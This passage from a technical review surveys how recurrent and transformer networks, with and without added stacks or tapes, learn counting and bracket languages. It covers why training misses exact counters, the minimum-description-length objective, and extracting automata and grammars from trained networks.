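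These networks had no recurrent connections between hidden units, so they could carry information from one time step to the next only through the added memory. On a^n b^(2n), a network with two stacks learned a solution that its designers had not specified. The first stack grows with each a and empties over the first half of the b's. While it empties, the second stack stores a marker and then one item for each b. The second stack pops these items over the second half of the b's, and the string ends when the marker reappears.

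Most of these languages need only counters, and Joulin and Mikolov expected that a finer search over settings would bring the LSTM to 100% too. Languages with several types of brackets are a better test of the stack.

### Matching several bracket types

In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained three networks with added memory. The Stack-RNN adds a stack to a plain recurrent network, and the Stack-LSTM adds one to an LSTM. The Baby-NTM has a row of 104 memory cells and always reads and writes at the first one. It can shift the cells' contents left or right, and it can either move the value that falls off one end to the other end or discard it.

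They trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, tested on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100, and scored whole strings as in their Dyck-1 experiments. The table gives the mean percentage over ten runs, then the median:

| Language | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 1.4, 1.0 | 99.99, 100 | 87.5, 98.3 | 68.7, 99.9 |
| Dyck-3 | 0.04, 0.02 | 80.0, 100 | 55.5, 61.5 | 44.5, 23.4 |
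| Dyck-6 | 0.01, 0 | 99.9, 99.99 | 98.2, 99.2 | 99.9, 99.97 |
| Marked palindromes, second half in other letters | 0, 0 | 60.0, 100 | 60.0, 100 | 53.3, 66.6 |

Dyck-6 looks easier than Dyck-3 only because its networks were larger. For the first two languages, each memory cell held one number. With cells that size, the best score on Dyck-6 was 60.4%. Suzgun and colleagues then increased the cells to five numbers and the hidden units from eight to twelve, which produced the scores in the table.

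The means and medians differ because some runs failed outright. On Dyck-3, eight of the ten Stack-RNNs were perfect and the mean was 80%, so the other two scored close to zero. This suggests that models usually failed because they hadn't learned to use the memory, rather than because errors built up over a long string. Strings of 100 symbols are also too short to test for much drift. If each intended operation had a weight of 0.999, the correct sequence would still have 0.90 of the total weight after 100 symbols.

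Palindromes whose two halves use the same letters were much harder. With one number per cell, only three of 90 runs learned them. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the networks confused letters in the second half with letters they needed to store. With five numbers per cell, accuracy was almost perfect.

### Following several possible stacks

Unmarked palindromes such as 0110 are also difficult because nothing marks where the second half begins. After the machine reads 011, the second 1 could belong to the first half and need to be pushed, or it could start the second half and require a pop. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton follows both possibilities and keeps any that succeed.

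The stack of Joulin and Mikolov also sums over many sequences of operations, but it applies the same push and pop weights to all of them, so it cannot pop only in the sequences where the top symbol matches. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, gave each possible sequence its own state and top symbol, and let its next operation depend on them. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the string's length, but an algorithm from 1974 merges their shared parts, so the running time grows only with the cube of the length.

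The networks trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols and were tested on strings of 40 to 100. Each network was scored by how far its predicted probabilities fell short of the true ones, not by the share of strings it got right. Within the training lengths, the network with the new stack came closest to the true probabilities on marked and unmarked palindromes and on the "hardest context-free language", which hides a bracket string among decoys. On Dyck-2, every kind of stack network learned quickly.

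On strings longer than 80 symbols, other stack networks sometimes outperformed the nondeterministic one, even though its stack can express more languages. DuSell and Chiang suggest that the nondeterministic network fitted the training distribution more tightly.

### Copying and tapes

A single stack suits reversing a string but not copying it. After the network reads 01, the 1 is on top of the stack, but a copy has to start with the 0. With a tape, the network can return to the 0 and read forwards. Two stacks can do the same if one holds everything to the left of the reading position and the other everything to its right, although moving symbols between them takes time.

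In the string 01#10#01, a network has time to move the first part to a second stack while it reads the middle part. It can pop 1 and then 0 from its first stack and push them onto the second, which leaves 0 on top, ready for the final part. In 01#01, the copy begins immediately after the marker, so the network has no time to move the symbols first.

*The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (DuSell and Chiang, 2022) tested both patterns with training strings of 40 to 80 symbols. A network with three ordinary soft stacks and a network with a nondeterministic stack both learned the three-part pattern, but the nondeterministic stack network did not generalize well to unseen lengths. Only the nondeterministic stack network learned the direct copy. It can use different branches of its computation as separate stacks. None of the networks learned to copy a string without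 a marker between the two copies, as in 0101.

The nondeterministic stack also handled an alphabet of 200 symbols with only three kinds of stack symbol, by storing information in the proportions of different possible stacks. Rounding probably wouldn't fix drift in such a network, because it would erase those proportions.

In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, the Tape-RNN, unlike the Stack-RNN, duplicated strings perfectly in its best run, but neither network passed the Binary Multiplication or Solve Equation tasks.

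A tape also has to grow with the input to add power at every length. DuSell and Chiang point out that a network with finite precision and a tape of fixed size is still a finite automaton. The Baby-NTM had enough cells (104) for test strings of 100 symbols, but it would eventually run out on deeper nesting.

### Stability at 400 symbols

In *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, Das and Mali (2024) tested stack networks at greater lengths. They call a network stable if its states, stack contents and answers match those of the correct pushdown automaton at every length. They argue that an unstable network eventually does no better than an untrained one. But their proof assumes that the unstable network's answers become unrelated to the correct ones, which need not happen. For example, a counter that is off by one accepts the wrong string but still rejects most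 others.

They trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols and compared ordinary training with training in which some parts kept their random starting weights. The paper is inconsistent about which parts these were. Its abstract credits freezing the memory, while its results table describes networks in which training changed only the memory. These are the percentage accuracies on a^n b^n c^n for the best of ten runs:

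| Network | 40–100 symbols | 100–200 | 200–400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fully trained | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| Joulin–Mikolov stack, fully trained | 99 | 94 | 81 |
| Nondeterministic stack, fully trained | 98 | 94 | 85 |
| Joulin–Mikolov stack, partly trained | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Nondeterministic stack, partly trained | 98 | 85 | 72 |
| LSTM, partly trained | 96 | 98 | 99 |

Das and Mali conclude that freezing some parts makes learning more stable. But a rule that always repeats the previous symbol would also produce the scores in the last row. It is wrong only three times per string, at the two changes of letter and at the end. If accuracy is the share of symbols predicted correctly, the rule scores about 96%, 98% and 99% in the three ranges. The partly trained LSTM's rising score is therefore not evidence that it counts.

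Even with their stacks, the fully trained networks did worse than this rule on the longest strings. On the three-part copying pattern, a perfect network would score only about 83%, because the first part of each string is random. The fully trained network with a nondeterministic stack fell from 82% to 75% and then 67%. The other networks scored between 41% and 56% beyond 100 symbols.

### Stacks inside transformers

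A stack can also replace one of a transformer's attention layers. DuSell and Chiang (2023) replaced the attention in the middle layer of five with stack attention, which averages over sequences of stack operations instead of directly over earlier symbols. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) uses a different arrangement, in which the attention weights mark the earlier input symbol that is currently on top of the stack.

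DuSell and Chiang again trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols and tested on strings of up to 100. With the Joulin–Mikolov stack, the transformer learned to push at opening brackets and pop at closing ones. It did better than a standard transformer on every language except the hardest context-free one. The transformer with a nondeterministic stack did best on that language within the training lengths, but it overfitted to those lengths on Dyck-2 and marked palindromes. An LSTM with the same kind of stack generalized better to longer strings.

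The transformer's other four layers still used ordinary attention, and its inputs had sinusoidal position encodings. Adding a stack does not remove those sources of error. DuSell and Chiang suggest that different position encodings might help.

### Does the stack build in the answer?

Designers give stack-augmented networks a last-in, first-out memory, which is exactly what bracket matching requires. The networks only have to learn what to store and when to push and pop, so their success is weak evidence that neural networks learn hierarchical structure without built-in help.

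Sun and colleagues argue that providing a stack is more efficient. With N symbols and a maximum depth of L, a stack has roughly N^L possible contents. A network without a stack would have to learn an internal state for each one, and it would typically work only up to some length. Learning to control a ready-made stack is still difficult, as the failed runs on Dyck-3 and palindromes show.

The results on copying strengthen the objection because they show that success depends closely on how well the memory suits the task. Networks with one ordinary stack learned to reverse sequences but not to copy them directly.

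Adding a stack brings little or no gain on natural-language tasks, which were not designed around one. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, Joulin and Mikolov measured a perplexity of 118 for their stack network and 115 for an LSTM, where lower is better. DuSell and Chiang measured 92.8 for a standard transformer, 98.7 for a transformer with the ordinary soft stack and 88.5 for one with the nondeterministic stack. In their small German-to-English translation experiment, neither stack helped consistently.

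## Why does training miss the exact counter?

An LSTM can count exactly, but gradient descent almost always produces one that miscounts on longer strings. Researchers have offered three explanations: gradient descent fails to find the exact weights, exact counting brings no benefit on short training strings, or the training objective (the quantity that training minimizes) is lower for an inexact network.

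Comparing a trained network with a known exact one helps separate these explanations. If the exact network scores worse on the training objective, a better search would not help. If it scores better, the search failed to find it. The evidence so far points to all three causes. Short strings barely distinguish exact counters from inexact ones, so standard objectives tend to favour the inexact ones, and objectives that favour exact counters are hard to optimize.

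### The best of 3,360 LSTMs

In the 2024 study that introduced the hand-built LSTM for a^n b^n, Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the same size on the language. They tried 3,360 configurations, varying the training set size, random seed, starting weights, dropout rate, early stopping rule and use of two standard weight penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares).

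The network selected for having the lowest loss on separate validation strings was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its memory cells counted, but the cell's value fell slightly below zero before the end of the string.

Training was very unlikely to correct this error, because the random process that generated the training strings produces one with n of 73 or more about once in 200 billion draws.

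The network still scored 77.3% on a test of every n from 1 to 1,500, because the score counts predictable symbols, nearly all of them b's, instead of whole strings. In a long string, the network can predict many b's correctly before it predicts the end too early. The 72 shortest strings contain 0.2% of the predictable symbols, so nearly all of the 77.3% comes from strings that the network gets wrong. If it fails on every string from n = 73 onwards, it gets fewer than 5% of the strings right.

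A network that always predicted b would score 99.87% without counting, but the error rate is still evidence of how this network failed. A network that stopped one b early for every 73 a's would get between 1% and 2% of the symbols wrong. This network got 23% wrong, which suggests that its error grew faster than n, as it does when a memory leaks.

### Which network has the lower loss?

Lan and colleagues then compared the trained network with the hand-built one under four objectives. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a network gave to the symbols that came next. The L1 and L2 rows add the penalty to cross-entropy at the weakest strength tested, and the MDL row is in bits. Each number is the lowest loss found in a small area around that network.

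| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network | Best one trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The network in the last column has a lower cross-entropy than the hand-built one, although the hand-built network gives the true probabilities. This is possible because a finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly. If slightly more than 30% of the sampled strings happen to stop at a certain length, a network lowers its cross-entropy by learning that chance excess.

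That network also has smaller weights, so it scores better than the hand-built one under an L1 or L2 penalty of any strength. Even a perfect search would therefore not return the hand-built network.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1 and L2, because the hand-built network saturates its gates with weights of 127 and 254, far larger than necessary. By a rough calculation, using the smallest weights that saturate the gates in 32-bit arithmetic would reduce its losses to about 39 under L1 and 750 under L2. Both are still well above the trained network's losses, because saturation requires large weights and L1 and L2 penalize them.

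### ReLU networks that unlearn counting

A ReLU unit can count without saturating, so large weights cannot explain its failures. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* that a single ReLU unit counts exactly if its recurrent weight is 1 and opening and closing brackets change its value by equal and opposite amounts, with opening brackets increasing it. A linear unit must meet the same conditions, except that opening brackets need not increase its value. Such a ReLU unit ignores surplus closing brackets and checks only that every opening bracket is eventually closed.

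Researchers shifted the network's recurrent weight and upward step slightly from their exact values and measured two common losses on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. The network with the exact values made no errors on strings of 1,000 symbols, but neither loss was lowest at those values.

They also started training from the exact weights, and the networks moved away from them. The table gives the mean first point of failure on Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols, for the runs whose loss fell substantially or started low:

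| Loss | Random start | Exact start |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 846 | 905 |
| Cross-entropy | 848 | 844 |

An exact start therefore gave little or no lasting advantage in counting, although more of those runs converged.

The trained networks tended to have a recurrent weight slightly above 1 and a step up slightly smaller than the step down. These faults can cancel at depths common in training. Suppose the recurrent weight is 1.001, the step up is 0.99 and the step down is 1. After ten opening brackets and ten closing ones, the counter is back to almost exactly zero. After fifty of each, it is about 2.1 too high. The training strings reached a maximum depth of 8.5 on average, so they would provide little evidence against such a network.

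El-Naggar and colleagues found that their linear networks came closer to the exact conditions when trained on longer strings. This supports the data explanation, though it does not show that longer strings alone would be enough.

### Measuring information instead of size

The minimum description length (MDL) objective is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the training data using the network. Lan and colleagues argue that L1 and L2 regularization measure the wrong thing, because a small weight can still take many bits to write down. A network could use such weights to memorize accidental patterns in the training set.

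Their code writes each weight as a fraction. It encodes a whole number as a row of 1s, one for each of the number's binary digits, followed by a 0 and then the digits themselves. The row of 1s tells the reader where the number stops. The weight +2/5 becomes:

| Part | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | 1 | 1 |
| Numerator 2, binary 10 | 11010 | 5 |
| Denominator 5, binary 101 | 1110101 | 7 |

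The full code is 1110101110101, which is 13 bits long. By the same rule, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits and a weight of 0.127, or 127/1000, takes 37. By contrast, the L2 penalty is a million times larger for 127 than for 0.127.

Before scoring the trained networks, Lan and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. The hand-built network scored almost 2,000 bits better than the trained one. Both encode the data about equally well, so the difference comes from the length of the networks' own descriptions. Most of the hand-built network's weights are zero, and a zero takes few bits to write down.

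### Evolving small networks

Gradient descent cannot minimize this code length because the length changes in jumps. Moving a weight from 1/2 to 501/1000 hardly affects the network's behaviour but lengthens that weight's code from 9 bits to 41.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm repeatedly picks two networks at random from a population, copies the one with the better MDL score, randomly changes the copy and replaces the other network with it. A change can add or remove a unit or connection, or alter a weight or activation function. The main experiments used 125,000 networks and 25,000 generations.

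After training on 500 strings with n up to 22, the best evolved network for a^n b^n had a single hidden unit, which counted up for each a and down for each b. It got every predictable symbol right for the next 1,001 values of n, and Lan and colleagues proved that it works for all n. The best conventionally trained network scored 99.8%, which is about what a network would score if it missed the end of every string.

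To isolate the effect of the objective, they kept the search the same and changed only what it minimized. These are the results for a^n b^n, with cross-entropy in bits per symbol:

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network description only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Data only | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | Infinite |
| Data + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
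| Data + L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | Infinite |
| MDL | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

An infinite value means that the network assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. The MDL network fitted the training strings less closely than every other network except the one that ignored the data, but it did best on the test.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the fraction code. MDL also penalizes every unit and connection, while L1 and L2 penalize only the size of the weights, so some of MDL's advantage may come from keeping the network small.

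On Dyck-1, the network evolved using 500 training strings gave every impossible symbol a probability below 0.5% at every step. The best conventional network did so at only 10.8% of steps. The test strings were new but came from the same random process as the training strings, so this was not mainly a test of generalization to longer strings.

On Dyck-2, the search did not find the correct network, even though that network had a better MDL score than any the search produced. Lan and colleagues designed the correct network by hand, with a working stack, and it scored 147,804 bits, where lower is better. The best evolved network scored 148,497 bits, with twice the usual population and 20,000 training strings. One suggested reason for the failure is that a partly built stack is of no use, so small improvements do not lead to a complete one.

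### Starting from perfect networks

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with correct networks, so that the search didn't have to find them, and tested whether optimizing each objective preserved them. One experiment let the genetic algorithm change the whole network, and another let it change only the weights. A third used gradient descent, which cannot minimize MDL. Gradient descent also cannot train the Dyck-2 network, because that network contains operations without usable gradients.

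The table shows the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the theoretical minimum. An asterisk marks networks that gave zero probability to a correct symbol, which would make the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with a tiny probability.

| Language and method | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n, whole network | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 13.0* |
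| Dyck-1, whole network | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 15.1* |
| Dyck-2, whole network | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 12.5* |
| a^n b^n, weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dyck-1, weights only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2, weights only | 0.0 | 2.8* | 11.2* | 19.5* |
| a^n b^n, gradient descent | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dyck-1, gradient descent | – | 5.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

The differences are large when the search can change the whole network. When it can change only the weights, they are still large on Dyck-2, but on a^n b^n they are too small to show that any network lost count. The gradient descent results for L1 and L2 are also limited to a single penalty strength.

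The loss measures how well a network's probabilities match the true ones, not whether it counts correctly on long strings. The Dyck test strings had at most ten symbols. The a^n b^n test included values of n up to 1,000 above the training range, but it weighted each string by its probability. The longest strings therefore contributed almost nothing to the loss unless the network gave a correct symbol zero probability.

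Training with MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. When it could change the whole Dyck-2 network, the network's description shrank from 579 bits to 327, and test loss was 2% worse. The smaller network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total score was better. Because that 9-bit gap grows with the number of strings and the network's description stays the same length, the perfect network would have scored better with about thirty times as much data.

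### Objections to the MDL argument

One objection is that gradient descent may favour simple solutions by itself, so results from genetic algorithms may not carry over to ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues reply that gradient descent can't repair a flawed objective. They suggest that when networks trained with it generalize well, this may be because training has not fully minimized the loss. In the ReLU experiments, gradient descent moved the networks away from exact weights, which supports part of this reply.

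The 2024 comparison is also limited to small areas around two kinds of known solution. An LSTM of that size has 108 weights and biases, but each map of the loss covered only a two-dimensional slice with 2,601 points. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that L1 or L2 might have a perfect network as its minimum somewhere else, and that an imperfect network might have a better MDL score than theirs. They consider both unlikely.

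The maps were also an easy test for MDL. The hand-built network's weights are mostly zeros and a few whole numbers, and a random step turns them into long fractions. Almost any network with such simple weights would have the shortest description in its neighbourhood, whether or not it counted correctly. The comparison between the hand-built and trained networks is stronger evidence, but it has a similar weakness, since gradient descent rarely stops at weights that are short fractions.

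There is also a theoretical case for penalizing large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step, so that a tiny weight cannot encode many digits. If such a network can run in a loop with unlimited memory, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function is closely tied to the length of the shortest program for it, so a weight penalty measures simplicity.

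The theorem does not justify using L1 and L2 for the LSTMs described here, because it applies in the limit of increasingly complex functions, and a^n b^n is very simple. It also concerns the best possible weights rather than the weights that training finds.

### Changing the objective, the penalty or the data

A differentiable version of MDL now exists, but it has not solved the search problem. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution and make weights cheap to describe if they cluster around a few shared values. The resulting cost changes smoothly, so gradient descent can minimize it. They tested it with transformers on Parity:

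| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks were perfect on the training data. The hand-built solution scored much better under the new objective, but gradient descent starting from random weights did not find anything close to it. In a simpler experiment, Shaw and colleagues found that the shared values had merged into one broad cluster, which removed much of the benefit of clustering.

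Recent work on language models also casts doubt on standard penalties. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, which, much like an L2 penalty, shrinks the weights a little at each training step. They trained transformers on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them on texts of 4,000 to 8,000. Performance on the longer texts peaked and then declined as training continued. The decline began sooner with weight decay, and the best score was 55% higher without it.

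Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout improved performance on longer texts, especially when they applied it immediately before each linear layer. Their tasks mostly involved finding information in long texts, so the benefit may not extend to exact counting. The best LSTM among the 3,360 configurations used no dropout.

More informative training data can make ordinary gradient descent much more successful. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on step-by-step records of an expert program working on a grid of symbols. Each record shows what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. A network trained on 25 records of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits in tests. The loss was squared error, with no MDL term.

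This result weakens the claim that standard objectives always prevent exact learning, but the task avoids the main difficulty of counting, which is storing a growing value exactly. The grid stores the numbers, so the network only has to switch between a few internal states.

Papazov and colleagues also trained a version with probabilistic state transitions. After training, they replaced each set of probabilities with its most likely outcome, which has the same effect as forcing the network to saturate. The resulting machines performed binary arithmetic exactly. Rounding works here because the correct machine has a finite set of states. An LSTM counter would also need its steps up and down to be equal in size after rounding.

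## What machines have been extracted from these networks, and what does drift mean for them?

Researchers have extracted finite automata, grammars, pushdown automata and short programs from trained networks. Several of these machines count or match brackets correctly at every length, although the networks they came from do not. An exact machine extracted from a drifting network is right on long strings that the network gets wrong, so it is correct about the language but has low fidelity to the network.

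### Clustering and its limit

The oldest method of extracting a machine from a recurrent network is to cluster its hidden states, as Delétang and colleagues did for Parity. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues introduced this method in the early 1990s. Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its states to match the automaton for that language.

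*Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues, 2017) used the smallest number of clusters at which the extracted automaton agreed with the network on more than 99% of validation strings. For several regular languages, the paper found that the network's hidden state returned to exactly the same vector it had held earlier in the string. A network in such a cycle follows the same path each time the same symbols recur, so no error can build up.

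A counter has no such cycle while the count is rising. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats every distinct hidden vector as a state, which works for Parity. On a^n b^n, the same procedure would add a new state for every extra a. Drift would add even more states, because a drifting counter does not return to exactly the same value after each `()` pair. It might reach 0.01 after the first pair and 0.02 after the second, and each value would become a separate state.

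### Extraction by queries

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query, without needing the network's hidden states. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language, and running the string through the network gives the answer. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton classifies every string correctly. If it does not, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

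L* decides which states it needs by adding the same endings to different beginnings. For a network that recognizes Dyck-1, the membership queries might give this table:

| Beginning | Nothing added | `)` added | `))` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | accept | reject | reject |
| `(` | reject | accept | reject |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept |
| `)` | reject | reject | reject |

With only the first two endings, `((` and `)` have identical rows, so L* merges them into one state that rejects everything. The resulting automaton accepts `()()` but rejects `(())`. If the network accepts `(())`, that string is a counterexample. L* then adds the ending `))`, which distinguishes `((` from `)`, and the next automaton is correct to depth 2.

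A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore compared the L* automaton with a second, rougher one, built by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. When the two automata disagree about a string, the network's output shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample; otherwise, the method splits a region and continues.

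Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network. But the two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network, so the search can stop too early.

### Balanced brackets to depth eight

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets with lower-case letters scattered among them. The training strings nested up to 11 deep, and both networks classified all of them correctly. L* then produced a series of automata, with counterexamples such as `(())` and `((()))` each leading to an automaton that was correct to one level deeper than the one before.

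The researchers compared their method with a search that tried random strings as possible counterexamples. Each extraction ran for up to 400 seconds:

| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest correct depth, guided search | 8 | 8 |
| Greatest correct depth, random search | 2 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on training strings, guided search | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Agreement with the network on training strings, random search | 87.12% | 94.19% |

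The agreement figures measure how closely the extracted automaton matches the network, not whether the automaton is correct. For the LSTM, 99.98% agreement means about nine disagreements in 44,816 strings, so the training strings hardly distinguish an automaton limited to depth 8 from an unlimited counter.

Late in the GRU extraction, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random search did not find this error. The next automaton included it and so described the network more accurately, although it no longer matched balanced brackets to any fixed depth.

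The method produced no usable automaton for some networks. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted the invalid string `25.net`. After three minutes, L* had built a 134-state automaton that matched the network on the training strings little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture.

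### A grammar from the growth of automata

No single automaton in such a series covers all depths, but the way the series grows suggests a rule that does. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that infers this rule. For a^n b^n, the ideal series begins like this:

| Automaton | Strings accepted | States | Piece added |
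|---|---|---|---|
| First | ab | 3 | |
| Second | ab, aabb | 5 | ab, after the first a |
| Third | ab, aabb, aaabbb | 7 | ab, after the second a |

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It traces each automaton and its successor in parallel from the start state and marks everything that exists only in the successor. In the second automaton, this is a path that leaves the state after the first a, reads ab, and then joins the old accepting state through one more b.
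2. It finds where the new piece attaches. Here that is the middle of the original ab, between the a and the b.
3. It writes this as a rule: another ab may go in the middle of an ab. The third automaton extends the second in the same way, by inserting ab into the middle of the piece just added.
4. It turns the rule into a grammar. A string S is either ab or aSb, which gives a^n b^n for every n from 1 upwards.

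In a real series, the first few automata are often wrong, and L* sometimes adds several pieces at once. The algorithm therefore ignores any piece that appears only once in the series. For a^n b^n, the extraction produced 18 automata, and the piece ab appeared 16 times.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each one, they trained a small two-layer LSTM on 10,000 correct strings and compared the extracted grammar with the intended one by hand:

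| Result | Languages | Cause of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | a^n b^n and three variants; Dyck-2 and Dyck-4; four other bracket languages | |
| 1 partly correct | Dyck-3 | Some nesting combinations appeared too rarely, and one wrong piece appeared twice |
| 3 incorrect | Languages whose repeated units or brackets have alternative forms, such as ab or cd | L* added the alternatives in separate steps, and the algorithm could not combine them |
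| 1 incorrect | Dyck-1 with optional extra symbols | The automata were noisy, and the resulting grammar did not keep brackets balanced |

The method handled Dyck-4 but not quite Dyck-3, so the outcome probably depends partly on the particular network and series. Yellin and Weiss suggest training several networks per language and keeping the rules that recur.

They also state that they aim to generalize beyond the finite language that the network has learned. The method can recover a perfect grammar even if the network does poorly on deeper strings, because the early automata describe shallow strings that the network handles well. The algorithm goes from about 17 levels of nesting to infinitely many by assuming that the growth continues. Comparing the extracted grammar with the intended one tests whether the grammar is correct, not whether it matches the network on long strings.

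The noise filter also removes evidence of drift. If an LSTM first accepts a string with one b too many at n = 50, a series that stops near n = 17 ends before the error appears. If the error appears only once, the algorithm discards it.

### Strings that an extraction leaves out

Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extracted a perfect grammar from a transformer trained on Dyck-1, even though the transformer accepted many unbalanced strings.

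They started from a method that Barbot, Bollig and colleagues published in 2021, which learns a grammar directly instead of inferring it from a series of finite automata. The method represents each balanced string as a tree. An opening bracket has two branches, one for its contents and the other for its closing bracket and everything after it. A version of L* learns which trees belong to the language. Unbalanced strings have no tree of this form, so the method treats them as rejected without running them through the network.

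For the transformer, this gave a two-rule grammar that describes Dyck-1 exactly. da Silva and Yovine then changed the method to also run unbalanced strings through the network. The transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 unbalanced strings, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones.

The 79% does not estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general, because the algorithm chose the strings, and each accepted string influenced which strings the algorithm tried next. But a single accepted unbalanced string shows that the network does not recognize Dyck-1.

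The two-rule grammar is very weak evidence about this network. The original method checks only balanced strings, so with one bracket type and no other symbols, it would extract the same grammar from a network that accepted every string. Da Silva and Yovine confirmed the problem by applying the method to an artificial recognizer that accepts everything. The method still extracted a small grammar of balanced strings.

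### Rounding a stack network

Extraction is more direct for stack networks because their pushes and pops are already visible. Sun and colleagues rounded each stack operation to a full push, a full pop or no action, and rounded or clustered the hidden states. They then recorded how each symbol and stack reading changed the state, which gave them a pushdown automaton.

For brackets, the automaton had four states. One handled the start of the string, one did all the pushing and popping, and the other two checked at the end whether the stack was empty. For a^n b^n, the rounded network used six states, and merging equivalent ones left four.

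These automata often outperformed the networks they came from, because rounding stops small errors from building up.

The palindrome automaton was more complicated than necessary. The simplest machine Sun and colleagues knew of needs two working states, one for before the middle marker and one for after it, plus a "trap state" for illegal strings. The extracted machine had six working states and a trap state. Before the marker, it moved among four states according to the letters it had read, although the stack already stored those letters. Both machines recognize the same language, so the extra states can't be inferred from the network's correctness alone.

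The trap state was also partly the researchers' own addition. Once a mismatch makes a string illegal, the machine should stay in the trap until the string ends, but the rounded network sometimes left it. On the illegal string bbcbabacabab, for example, it ended in an ordinary state. Sun and colleagues therefore stopped reading a string as soon as the network entered the trap, both in their test on all 21.5 million strings of up to 15 symbols and in the final automaton. The rounded network achieved its perfect score with this rule added.

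### Networks designed for extraction

Another approach is to build definite states into the network from the start. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) gives a recurrent network a small set of learned reference vectors. At each step, the network replaces its new hidden state with a weighted mixture of these vectors, with the most weight on the closest matches. If one weight is close to 1, the network is in effect in a single state.

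A GRU's only memory is its hidden state, so this turns the whole network into something close to a finite automaton. Wang and colleagues trained these GRUs on five regular languages and recovered the smallest correct automaton for each. The networks had 50 reference vectors but used only as many as each language required.

In an LSTM, the method restricts the hidden state but not the memory cell, which can still count. The next table shows the percentage of errors on bracket strings after training on nesting depths up to five.

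| Test strings | LSTM | State-regularized LSTM | State-regularized LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, up to 200 symbols | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Depth 10, up to 200 symbols | 20.7 | 22.7 | 0.4 |
| Depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3 | 54.0 | 2.0 |

The ordinary LSTM's error rate rose from 0.2% to 20.7% when depth doubled but the length limit stayed the same, so greater depth caused errors even without longer strings.

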